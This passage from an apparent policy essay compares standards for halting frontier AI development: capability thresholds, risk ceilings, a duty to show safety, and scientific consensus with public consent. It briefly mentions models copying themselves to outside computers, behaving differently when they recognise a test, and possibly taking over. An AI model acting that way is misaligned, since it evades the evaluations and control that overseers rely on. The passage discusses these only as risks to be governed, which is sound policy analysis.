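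Even a pause that suits both sides at first may not last. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries can sustain one for about 19 months before checking on each other costs more than cooperation is worth. The pause could last almost 32 months if checking cost half as much, but would never start if it cost twice as much. The numbers are illustrative, but the example again suggests that better verification would make a halt easier to justify, whatever one thinks of the danger.

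### Standards that do not wait for harm

Governments could decide in advance which findings would start a halt and which would end it. People have proposed several standards of this kind, and each one calls for a different observation:

| Standard | What would start a halt | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | Tests show that a model can design a better successor without human help, or copy itself to outside computers and keep running | Outside testers try to defeat the safeguards and fail |
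| Risk ceiling | Independent assessors put the danger above an agreed limit | Their estimate falls below the limit |
| Duty to show safety | A developer cannot satisfy a regulator that its next model is safe | The developer produces the evidence |
| Scientific consensus and public consent | In the strict version, nothing, because the halt applies until both exist | Most relevant scientists agree that the work is safe, and voters or their representatives accept it |

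A capability threshold is the easiest evidence to observe. Barnett and colleagues give a model's ability to copy itself as an example, and Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can automate AI research. But a test can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The testers may have asked the wrong question, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test.

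Companies have also found it hard to keep promises based on thresholds. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its delay that November was voluntary, and OpenAI tightened its security and released Astra despite the model's hacking ability. Crossing a threshold has led companies to add safeguards. It would lead to a halt more reliably if somebody other than the developer had to act on it.

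A risk ceiling limits the danger itself. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, gives the example of capping the existential risk from each company at 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors. If the catastrophe killed all 8.2 billion people, a company at that limit would account for 82 million expected deaths a month, about 16 times the roughly 5 million monthly deaths from all causes today.

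A lower ceiling on risk would mean a longer delay, and nobody knows how much longer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A ceiling close to 1 per cent a month, with no more than a year of delay, could reduce that to 8 per cent. This works only if safety research is productive enough, and no one has measured how far a month of it reduces the danger. If the research proved much less productive, developers could not stay within both the ceiling and the one-year limit. A government that cared more about the ceiling would then have to accept a longer delay, which would mean a halt.

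Geoffrey Hinton's comparison with drug companies points to the third standard, a duty to show safety. A developer without good evidence that its model was safe would have to stop, even if nobody had proved the model dangerous. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strongest versions of this idea. If people must show that a choice is harmless before they make it, they cannot choose to do nothing either, because doing nothing also has risks. A halt would fail the same test if it delayed a cure for cancer. The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only the few most capable systems and lets a regulator weigh the dangers of a halt against those of continued development.

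It is harder to say what evidence of safety a developer could offer. As a rule of thumb, about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than once in 1,000 trials. This works for a drug because the patients in the trial resemble the patients who will take it. A test of an AI system doesn't resemble a situation in which the system could take over, and nobody can repeat that situation 3,000 times. A developer would have to explain why the system could not or would not take over, and outsiders would have to look for flaws in the explanation. In the AI Futures Project's example, requiring companies to make such a case reduces the danger from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent, so a duty to show safety may still allow a lot of risk if the regulator is lenient.

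The fourth standard comes from the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest what a scientific consensus might rest on, including a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years. Repeating the survey of AI researchers would show whether the 38 per cent who fear a disaster had shrunk to almost nothing. Legislatures could test public consent with a vote. In a poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, so the public has not consented yet.

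This standard could become a permanent ban, since a minority of scientists may never be satisfied. Under the statement, scientists must agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone may build it. Many governments act as if scientists must first agree that it is dangerous, which is a much higher bar for a halt. Governments did not wait for such agreement before deciding to halve CFCs.
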